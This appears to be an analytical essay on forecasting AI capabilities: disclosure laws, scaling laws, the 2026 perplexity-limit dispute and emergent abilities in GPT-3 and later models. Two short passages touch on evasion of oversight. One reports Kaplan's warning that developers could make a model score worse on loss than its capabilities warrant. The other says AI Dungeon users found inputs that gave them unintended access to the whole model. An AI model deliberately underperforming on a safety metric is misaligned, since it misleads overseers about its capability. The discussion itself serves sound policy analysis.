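California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American state law to make some of AI development visible to outsiders. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using a model internally. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report summarizing their risk assessments and the results. They have 15 days to notify the state of a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers above the same revenue threshold. It also requires them to publish frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report incidents (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*).

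Some of the most useful information will go only to officials. Under SB 53, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's law requires developers to disclose more than this about unreleased models, and SB 53 exempts the summaries from public records requests. Companies may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages from what they publish. In the EU, developers must document the compute used for training and give this information to the AI Office on request, but they need not publish it.

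Neither American law requires companies to publish a model's compute, parameter count or amount of training data, or to announce that they have a more capable model in-house. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and other later training toward its 10²⁶ threshold, which closes one of the gaps in a simple compute count, but it excludes compute used while the model runs. Forecasters will therefore get better information about how companies judge the risks of the models they release, but very little that would help them place the next model on a scaling curve. State officials who see the quarterly summaries may know more, if the companies' own assessments are sound and the emergency services office has someone who can interpret them.

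## Scaling laws: what compute predicts, and what it leaves out

Premise 2 is that anyone who knows a model's compute, size and amount of training data can work out its loss before training starts. Developers do this routinely, and their predictions are accurate enough that they rely on them when committing to very expensive training runs. Outsiders can do less with the formulas used for these predictions, because their constants depend on how a particular company trains its models.

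### The power law of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported training many language models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, on up to 23 billion tokens of text. When they plotted loss against compute with both axes logarithmic, the points fell on a straight line across about eight orders of magnitude. A relationship of this kind is a power law. For developers who divide their compute as well as possible between a bigger model and more data, the fit was

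L = (k / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the compute, and k is a constant that depends on how the researchers cut text into tokens. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so the loss falls by 11 percent. The next 11 percent costs ten times as much again. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, about a million times, which would take eight and a half years if compute grew fivefold a year.

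The researchers also found that many details an outsider wouldn't know had little effect on loss. For example, a wide network with 6 layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a narrower one with 48 layers. These findings made it reasonable to hope that compute alone would be enough for a forecast.

The formula must fail before the loss reaches zero, because nobody can predict every next word of a text with certainty. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the compute law eventually gives a loss below the minimum set by their separate power law for how low the loss can go with a given amount of data. They estimated that the two laws cross at roughly 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and expected their predictions to fail there or earlier. That much compute seemed many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3 used more than a third of it a few months later, and Grok 4 used nearly 600 times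 the crossing estimate. Models kept improving past the crossing, but by then developers had changed how they trained them.

### Chinchilla and the second formula

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) implied that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model about five times bigger but train it on only twice as much text. It suggested that "big models may be more important than big data." OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-3, training it on 1.7 tokens per parameter.

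Two years later a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, so it estimates how unpredictable the text itself is. The second term is the extra loss from having too small a model, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. The team then built a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. The formula gives:

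GPT-3: 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 = 2.00

Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

About four-fifths of GPT-3's avoidable loss came from too little data. Chinchilla had less than half as many parameters, which raised its loss by 0.022, but its extra training text lowered it by four times as much. Chinchilla also used nearly twice GPT-3's compute, so a fairer comparison is with Gopher, DeepMind's previous model, which used about the same compute as Chinchilla. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.99.

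So compute alone does not determine the loss. A forecaster also has to know how the developer split the compute between parameters and training tokens, and the leading companies no longer publish either number. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that traced the two teams' contradictory advice to experimental choices, such as which parameters to count and how carefully to tune models of each size. These choices matter most in small models, but developers applied the conclusions to large ones, and several gave their biggest models too little data as a result.

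### The correction of 2024

The 2022 constants were also wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) reconstructed the data from the published plots and refitted the formula. The original fit did not describe the reconstructed data well, and its error margins were implausibly narrow. Margins that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but the original team had probably done fewer than 500. The new constants were E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366.

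The original paper contained a clue to the error. For Gopher's compute, its formula gave an optimal size of 40 billion parameters, with about 60 training tokens per parameter. The paper's other two methods gave ratios much closer to the 20 tokens per parameter used for Chinchilla. The corrected formula gives 72 billion parameters and 18 tokens per parameter.

The correction hardly changes the losses of models that already existed when the DeepMind team did its work, but it matters a good deal for larger ones:

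| | Original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Best model possible with Grok 4's compute | 1.78 | 1.86 |
| Unlimited compute (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The two versions of the formula give predictions that differ by 0.01 for GPT-3 and by about 0.09 at Grok 4's compute. The second difference is larger than the whole improvement from GPT-3 to Chinchilla. Someone who checked both versions against the models of 2022 would have had little reason to prefer either, but would have got noticeably different predictions for 2025.

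### Forecasting GPT-4

The strongest evidence for premise 2 comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after the GPT-4 training run began, and without looking at any partial results, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It fitted a power law plus a constant floor to the losses of smaller models trained the same way, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction was very accurate.

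OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, which is closer to a measure of practical skill. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems, and a model passes one if its program works. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and extrapolated from the pass rates of models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The report shows the result for one group, the third easiest, where the prediction was again very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The method needed problems that small models could already solve occasionally, because OpenAI could not extrapolate from a pass rate of zero.

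OpenAI's accurate forecast of GPT-4's loss was impressive because it extrapolated across a factor of 10,000 in compute, but only OpenAI could have made it. The forecast required a series of small models built with GPT-4's recipe, and OpenAI kept that recipe secret, along with the model's size and training compute. The published graph gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. The public saw the forecast only when OpenAI released the finished model. A company can therefore have warning of its next model's loss, which is useful to others if the company shares the forecast in advance.

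### In what sense these are laws

Kaplan and colleagues compared their results to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without reference to individual molecules. Physicists can derive the gas law from the motion of molecules, so they can say when it will fail. Kaplan and colleagues hoped for a similar theory of language models, but researchers still haven't agreed on a derivation of the scaling laws. One candidate, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* by Michaud and colleagues (2023), treats a model's knowledge as many separate skills that it learns one by one, starting with the most frequently useful. If how often each skill is useful follows a power law, the total loss does too. This explanation is plausible, but other theories also lead to power laws.

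A scaling law that hasn't been derived from theory is a curve that has fitted the results so far, for one way of training. Its constants change with the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) points out that, for Gopher's compute, the DeepMind team's formula for one collection of web text gave an ideal size of 40 billion parameters, while another of the team's methods, applied to a different collection, gave 73 billion. Scaling laws can also extrapolate poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula described the original data well when fitted to all of it, but its predictions for held-out models got worse the further their compute was from that of the models used for the fit.

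Small experiments can also mislead when their settings are poorly chosen. Before training, researchers choose hyperparameters, such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and tested them on a model with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 16 they could not estimate one reliably, with 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. They needed so many combinations because small models are more sensitive to their settings. Among models with 4 million parameters, about 8 percent of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28 percent at 134 million.

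This partly helps outsiders, because a model with 4 million parameters takes less than an hour to train on a single chip, so a university can afford to train hundreds of them. But Lourie and colleagues warn against using such models to calculate the loss of a much larger one, since small errors compound. They recommend small experiments mainly for qualitative questions, such as which of two designs will be better at scale. A university's scaling law would also describe its own training recipe, which is unlikely to be the one OpenAI or Anthropic uses.

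### Why a small fall in loss can hide a large change

Even an exact forecast of the next model's loss might not reveal a dangerous skill, because loss is an average over all kinds of text and the skill may affect very little of it. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on knowing how to find a certain kind of software flaw. One model gives the right token a probability of 1 percent, for a loss of 4.6 on that token. The next model gives it 90 percent, for a loss of 0.1. The second model is good at a task the first could barely do, but this improvement lowers the average loss by only 4.5/10,000, or 0.00045.

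That is a fall of about 0.02 percent on a total loss of 2.00. Under the 2020 power law, less than half a percent more compute would have the same effect. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the shape of the network alone could change the loss by a few percent, over a hundred times as much, so no one watching the total would notice the fall. They made the general point themselves, comparing the loss to an economy whose steady growth does not reveal which technologies are behind it.

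Loss is related to ability, though. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their size and design differ. If so, for a given set of training data, each ability appears at a particular loss. But researchers usually learn what that loss is only after a model has reached it. Predicting performance on a particular task beforehand requires additional methods and assumptions.

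### The dispute over perplexity

These limitations became a practical matter in late 2026, when OpenAI suggested using loss to decide how far AI should go. On 22 November its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that developers should share perplexity as a basis for safety standards. Perplexity is e^L, the exponential of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. A perplexity of 7, roughly what the formula gives for Chinchilla, means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a random choice among seven tokens. Under his proposal, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that laboratories agree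 on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

Pachocki argued that training a model to predict text produces intelligence, and that most of AI developers' other work harnesses it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that loss has also remained informative while many benchmarks have become too easy. Loss also reflects better algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. For example, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the leaders of the 2020 research, said in early December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, often far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). An estimate of their compute based on their abilities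 would have been too high.

OpenAI's figures come from a fixed sample of its own code, so they are not comparable with the losses in the table above. Log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and had fallen below 0.8 by November 2026 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the research group METR, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

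Nobody could have inferred this acceleration from the public compute trend. With compute growing fivefold a year, the 2020 power law predicts that loss will fall about 8 percent a year. OpenAI's fell roughly 2.5 percent a year before the break and 18 percent a year after it. The comparison is rough, since the exponent of 0.05 came from web text and OpenAI's runs may not have grown at the industry's rate. Some of the break could also come from the measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord suggested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubted this but could not rule it out because OpenAI had used only a small amount of text. Still, outsiders learned of a sharp acceleration nine months after it began, and only because OpenAI chose to publish.

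Anthropic's reply came on 4 December from Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 paper. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool, one that can forecast how strong a model will be after it has learned to predict text, but a flawed basis for a limit. The most serious flaw is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. Some of the figures behind this objection, from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), are for OpenAI's models, with scores on an index of general capability:

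| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but the third-highest score, so a forecaster who ranked them by loss would have wrongly put it first.

Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used 19 reasoning models that anyone can download to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Among models with equal perplexity, newer ones scored higher on Epoch AI's capabilities index, by 6.9 points a year. That is about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. So a cap on perplexity might at most halve the speed of progress, if closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov considered far from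 certain. Measuring perplexity on code, web pages and other text produced similar results, so OpenAI's choice of code may not matter much.

Kaplan also objected that developers could manipulate the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. If a limit applied, they would want a model to score worse than its capabilities warrant, which is easy to arrange. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be as capable as any other model. Even figures that haven't been manipulated are hard to compare, because companies measure loss on different text. Outsiders can compare how fast two companies' loss curves fall, but not how low they are.

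Kaplan's last objection was that a limit on loss would give laboratories an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that the resulting models could be more dangerous than the ones the limit prevented. This is a stronger argument against a limit on loss alone than against publishing loss, and Kaplan published Anthropic's curve along with the reply. The curve included three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and the November model was well ahead of the company's best public model. Until then, outsiders had known of such models mainly from anonymous employees.

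In his article, Pachocki also forecast "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, without saying which ones. A model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the pace since February 2026, but nearly three years at the earlier pace. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.

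## GPT-3 and the abilities no curve had named

GPT-3 was an early test of Premise 3, that forecasters can work out a model's particular abilities from its loss or its compute. OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020 and described GPT-3 on 28 May, so readers could compare what the laws predicted with what the model could do.

### Learning a task from the prompt

Until then, developers who wanted a language model to do a particular job usually fine-tuned it, which means training it further on thousands of examples of that job. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, left out this step. They put a few solved examples into the prompt, the text that the model has to continue, and did not change its parameters. This is few-shot learning. One of their tasks was to restore words from rotated letters, and a short prompt for it might look like this:

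> lyinevitab = inevitably
> ableprob = probable
> denhid =

A model that has picked up the pattern continues with "hidden". GPT-3 solved 38 percent of these puzzles with 100 examples in the prompt, 22 percent with one example, and 4 percent with only an instruction (zero-shot). The training text is unlikely to contain such artificial puzzles, so the model was probably learning the task from the prompt.

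Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. They tested the models on more than two dozen public datasets and several new tasks, with zero, one and a few examples of each task.

### Arithmetic by model size

The new tasks included ten kinds of arithmetic, each with 2,000 problems written in ordinary words, such as "What is 48 plus 76?" Only exact answers counted as correct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports for five of the eight model sizes, with up to 50 solved problems in the prompt. The last column is for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

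| Parameters | 2-digit addition | 3-digit addition | 4-digit addition | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 32.1 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 51.6 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 0.4 | 57.5 |
| 175 billion | 100.0 | 80.4 | 25.5 | 71.2 |

Across the eight GPT-3 models, the trivia score rises by 6 to 14 points with each increase in size. Accuracy on three-digit addition stays below 1 percent for the six smallest models, then rises to 8 percent for the seventh and 80 percent for the largest, which has 175 billion parameters. The smallest model got three of the 2,000 addition problems right, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model got eighteen. A power law through those two points gives about 4 percent for the largest model, a twentieth of its actual score.

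GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The model's mistakes also looked like those of someone working out the sum, such as failing to carry a one.

GPT-3's loss landed almost exactly on the power law that Kaplan and colleagues had published in January, at about 100 times more compute than the earlier trend covered. Their formula for model size implies that going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters cuts the loss by about 18 percent if there is enough text, but it does not cover specific abilities such as addition. In their summary, they forecast only that larger models would "perform better and be more sample efficient", meaning that they would learn more from the same amount of text.

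The jump may have been less sudden than it looks in the table. OpenAI trained no models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the results don't show how models of intermediate size would have scored. OpenAI trained all eight models on the same amount of text, so the gap is also roughly a factor of 13 in compute, or about nineteen months of growth at the later rate of fivefold a year. A developer who scaled up at that pace and thought to test addition could have seen the 8 percent score more than a year before the 80 percent score. The public had no such lead time, because OpenAI published all eight models' scores at once.

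Some abilities did grow gradually, including writing news articles that pass as human work, the ability in the paper with the plainest potential for misuse. Brown and colleagues had about 80 Americans per model judge whether short news articles came from a person or a machine. The participants were right 76 percent of the time for the smallest model, 60 percent for the 6.7-billion-parameter model and 52 percent for the largest, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Other abilities never appeared, such as reversing the letters of a word, which even the largest model did correctly less than 1 percent of the time. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) argues that some abilities may not appear at any scale in models of a given design, so a forecaster who assumes that lower loss eventually brings every skill will sometimes raise a false alarm.

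### Who was surprised, and by what

GPT-3 surprised people by what it could do, how soon it could do it, and how others used it. These three kinds of surprise call for different remedies.

OpenAI's researchers had reason to expect few-shot learning in general, because their 2019 model, GPT-2, had shown a weak form of it. Without training for the task, GPT-2 correctly answered 4 percent of the factual questions in the Natural Questions dataset. It could also translate a little French, although OpenAI had filtered most non-English text out of the training data, leaving only 10 megabytes of French. Dario Amodei, who was at OpenAI when GPT-2 was developed, recalled in an interview that he had given the model five English sentences with French translations and a sixth without one (*Improving AI*, Amodei and Midha, 2023). The model picked up the task from the examples but translated terribly. He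 said some people saw a bad translation program, but he and his colleagues expected the ability to keep improving with scale.

That recollection came four years later, from someone whose company depends on scaling. The estimated several million dollars that OpenAI spent to train GPT-3 is better evidence. Because loss was falling smoothly with size, Brown and colleagues hypothesized that the ability to learn from a prompt might also improve strongly, and they presented GPT-3 as a test of this. They were right about that general ability.

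But the people who had bet on scaling had not predicted every skill that came with it. Amodei said that GPT-3's ability to write Python "really surprised" him, because conventional wisdom held that such models could not reason. The programs were simple, but some were new, and he estimated that Python made up between 0.1 and 1 percent of the training text.

Smaller models showed signs of some skills, but only to researchers who knew what to test. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, published five months after the GPT-3 results, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) compared the probabilities that models of different sizes gave to possible answers to 6 times 4. The smallest models favoured small numbers close to those in the question, somewhat larger ones gave more weight to multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest confidently chose 24. When asked for the first and second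 presidents of the United States, mid-sized models answered "George Washington" to both. In each case, the probability of the right answer rose smoothly with model size. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) suggests that other measures might make apparently sudden abilities predictable earlier. However, researchers must choose a skill to test before they can plot such a trend.

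Other researchers were surprised mainly by the timing. Earlier in 2020, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues had examined results on LAMBADA, a test in which a model supplies the last word of a passage. One recent record-holder was twice the size of another but had improved the score by only 1.5 percent, and they argued that expanding hardware and data by further orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". They were relying on a public trend, much as the argument for strategic warning recommends. Weeks later, GPT-3 raised the record from 68 percent to 86 percent.

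Size accounts for only part of that gain. GPT-3 scored 76 percent when given only the passage, and gained the other ten points when Brown and colleagues turned the test into a fill-in-the-blank exercise with solved examples, which made clear that the answer had to be a single word. The new format also raised the score of their model with 2.7 billion parameters from 67 percent to 78, well above the previous record, set by a model with 17 billion. So some of the apparent limit on progress came from how people had been prompting the models. Yet the format cut the smallest model's score from 43 percent to 22, so anyone who had tried it only on a model that small would have concluded that it lowered scores.

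"The Scaling Hypothesis," an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, argues that larger networks will keep gaining abilities. Branwen wrote it after GPT-3 and drew on that model's results, so it can't count as a forecast of GPT-3, although it is often cited as evidence that outsiders foresaw the model's abilities. It may count as a forecast of later models.

People can use a model in surprising ways even when its abilities are well known. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss anything, so the game gave them unintended access to the whole model. A better forecast of GPT-3's abilities would not have prevented this, because the game's makers had failed to anticipate how their customers would behave. Langan Riekhof and Lin describe a similar case, in which hobby drones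 were used to drop grenades.

### The argument of Ganguli and colleagues

Some of the people who had worked on GPT-3 and the scaling laws later moved to Anthropic, where they helped write the best-known statement of the problem. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argue that a large model's loss is highly predictable, while its "specific model capabilities, inputs, and outputs can't be predicted ahead of time". Both can be true because any single task contributes little to the average loss. Michaud and colleagues' theory of separately learned skills also allows for both.

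"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" gives three examples of capabilities that improved abruptly with scale. The most convincing is GPT-3's three-digit addition, because scores stay near zero across the six smallest models. The second is the performance of Gopher, a DeepMind model that preceded Chinchilla, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and language understanding. Versions with under 6 billion parameters scored below 30 percent, where guessing gives 25, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60. That gap of more than fortyfold in size could hide a gradual rise. The third is a set of Google models that write computer programs. Their success rate rose from 6 to 13 percent when their size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters, but this is a doubling from a low base.

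The researchers call a model's inputs unpredictable because people can ask it anything, so whole areas of competence can go unnoticed until someone asks. They demonstrated this with a use they reject, predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They gave descriptions of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, to language models that were not built for this task. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, had both the ability and a racial bias before the researchers thought to test for them. It was right 63 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for COMPAS, a risk-scoring program made for the task. When the description included race, the model's rate of wrongly predicting a new offence was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

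Outputs can be unpredictable even when the question is fixed. When asked to say something offensive, an AI assistant instead listed offences by other AI systems and got some of the facts wrong. However, Ganguli and colleagues also found that the share of rude or disrespectful text rose smoothly with model size. Someone could therefore have extended the curve for at least one harmful tendency, although they could not have seen that tendency in the loss.

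Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) also describes how predictable loss makes a large model a safer investment, so companies build more of them, even though nobody can work out in advance everything the models will do. It lists nine further models of roughly GPT-3's scale announced by January 2022, from companies in China, South Korea, Israel, Britain and the United States. This matters for lead time because, within twenty months of GPT-3's announcement, unexpected abilities could appear in any of ten models.

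The memo recommends giving academics more of the computing power that companies have, improving public tools for testing models, studying why abilities jump, sharing knowledge of red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), and experimenting with new forms of governance. Only the study of jumps is aimed directly at better forecasts. Most of the other measures would help people find out what a model can do once it exists. That is sensible if forecasts of particular abilities are poor, but it gives up much of the lead time that public trends were supposed to provide.

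### Abilities found after release

Examining a finished model may not reveal everything it can do either, because people may later discover how to get more out of it. Chain-of-thought prompting is the clearest example. An ordinary few-shot prompt might ask how many seats are free when 250 passengers are seated on a train with 8 carriages of 40 seats each, and give the answer, 70. A chain-of-thought prompt also includes the working: 8 × 40 = 320, and 320 − 250 = 70. The model then writes out its own working for the next problem and is more likely to get it right. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, says in a passage added later that the method brings out complex reasoning on mathematical, commonsense and symbolic problems. Researchers published the method in 2022, well after OpenAI had finished GPT-3, but it requires no new training, so someone could have used the same kind of prompt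 in 2020.

Elicitation is the prompting, tools or extra training needed to bring out what a model can do, and it can greatly change a test result. On three-digit addition, the same GPT-3 scored 34 percent with no examples in the prompt, 66 percent with one and 80 percent with many. Extra training can have an even larger effect, as when DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, though it may add ability as well as bring it out.

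Users also find abilities that developers have missed. Matuschak, in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, quotes a news report of a talk by Amodei. According to the report, OpenAI unexpectedly found during GPT-3's training that the model could speak Italian and write Python, and learned from a user's tweet after release that it could build websites in JavaScript. Amodei said a company has to "deploy it to a million people" to discover some of a model's abilities. He worried that a developer could unknowingly make a model that was very good at cyberattacks.

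GPT-3's Italian is weaker evidence than it sounds. OpenAI deliberately included more foreign-language text in GPT-3's training data than in GPT-2's, so someone who studied the data could have guessed that the model would know some Italian. Brown and colleagues tested translation between English and French, German and Romanian, but not Italian. In cases like this, "unanticipated" may mean only that nobody had checked. The worry about cyberattacks still applies, because a dangerous skill is dangerous even if nobody has checked for it.

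A finished and tested model may therefore have abilities that nobody has detected. A successful test shows that the model can do a task, but a failed one shows only that those prompts and tools did not work, and someone may find better ones next year. Published scores are thus closer to minimum estimates, at least for tasks whose answers the model has not memorised, and even a company that disclosed every test result would not be disclosing everything its model could do. When a company keeps a model for internal use, far fewer people are trying things with it, so the company may know less about its abilities than it would after a public release.

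### Warning without the details

A defender of public trends can accept all this and reply that strategic warning, as Davis defined it, need not include details. Ganguli and colleagues compare abrupt abilities to daily weather, which is harder to predict than seasonal averages. Someone who knows that winter is coming can insulate the pipes without knowing which night will freeze. Similarly, someone who read the scaling laws in January 2020 could have concluded that language models would soon do many more things, and started preparing without knowing that these would include three-digit addition or Python.

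This reply is good enough for the weak version of the argument. For the strong version, GPT-3 is a serious counterexample to premise 3. Its loss fell as predicted, but neither the loss nor the scores of the six smallest models pointed to accurate three-digit addition.

The reply also doesn't help officials choose which threats to prepare for. In early 2020 they could not have used the loss curve to rank automated programming above or below automated propaganda. People were already worried about fake news because GPT-2 could write passable articles, and that ability improved gradually. Programming, which is more relevant to hacking, surprised Amodei. General preparations, such as testing every new model broadly and retesting old ones when someone finds a better way to prompt them, would have helped with both. But a government that had to choose between propaganda specialists and computer security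 specialists would have had to guess.

The comparison with weather is also limited. People insulate their pipes before winter because pipes have frozen in past winters. There is no such record for a model larger than any before it, so the people preparing for it have to work out what might go wrong.

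## Emergent abilities: real jumps or effects of the score used

GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8 percent to 80 percent between one model size and the next. Researchers disagree about what a rise like this means. Some think the larger model acquired an ability that the smaller ones lacked. Others think ability improved steadily with model size, but the score didn't show it because an answer with one wrong digit got no credit. If the second group is right, a forecaster could have measured the steady improvement and extrapolated from it, and much of premise 3 would still hold.

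### What counts as emergent

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, a definition that most later work uses. In practice, they look for scores that stay near chance up to some scale and then rise well above chance. Chance is 25 percent on a question with four options, and close to zero when the model has to write out the answer.

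"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plots models' scores on three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication against training compute. The problems come from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. GPT-3 models score close to zero until about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models score close to zero until about 10²³ FLOP (68 billion parameters), which is about five times as much compute.

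Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, even at about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues had suspected that GPT-3's design was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. But Google's PaLM, which has the same general design as GPT-3, beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone who had trusted the flat curve and their explanation of it would have expected that scaling this design further wouldn't help.

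Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. They classed 58 as improving smoothly and 67 as emergent. On another 45, no model beat chance, and the remaining 40 fitted none of these groups, often because the results were too noisy. The researchers found no clear pattern in which kinds of task jumped. Arithmetic and mathematics, the best-known examples, jumped relatively rarely. Knowing what kind of task a dangerous ability involves would therefore not have helped anyone predict whether it would arrive gradually.

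The scale at which an ability appears is not fixed either. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA model had not, even though both had more parameters and used more training compute. Wei and colleagues thought better training data might be one reason. So a threshold measured in FLOP can go out of date within a year or two, as can a compute threshold set in law.

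Emergence has a stricter meaning in physics than in Wei and colleagues' definition, which requires only a flat stretch of scores followed by a rise. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, give the example of water turning to vapour. The density changes sharply even though the temperature changes smoothly and the forces between molecules stay the same. Physicists call this a phase transition, and Wei and colleagues borrowed the term. Hong and Hong cite an earlier review's caution that the term is only a metaphor for neural networks, because training happens far from the equilibrium that the physical theory assumes. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) compares claims about language models with the mechanisms that complexity scientists study, such as the way a simpler description can replace the details of a system's many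 parts. It also notes that some researchers call an ability emergent merely because nobody trained the model for it.

Fast improvement alone does not meet this definition. When the scores of Google's program-writing models rose from 6 to 13 percent, the smaller model could already solve some of the problems, so there was a trend to extrapolate. Whether an ability counts as emergent also depends on which models people have built and tested. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) imagines a world in which everyone used only large models, so nobody would know that smaller ones lacked the ability.

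### How steady progress can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Drawing on the scaling laws, they assume that a model's loss on each token of an answer falls smoothly as models grow. The loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the right token, so *p* rises smoothly toward 1.

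Now suppose that an answer needs L tokens (L is a length here, not the loss), and that the researcher counts it as correct only if every token is right. This score is called exact match. If getting one token right does not affect the chance of getting the next one right, the probability of a fully correct answer is *p* multiplied by itself L times:

exact match ≈ *p*^L

The table shows the percentage of fully correct answers for answers of three lengths.

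| *p* for each token | 1 token | 5 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80 | 33 | 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 90 | 59 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 77 | 8 |
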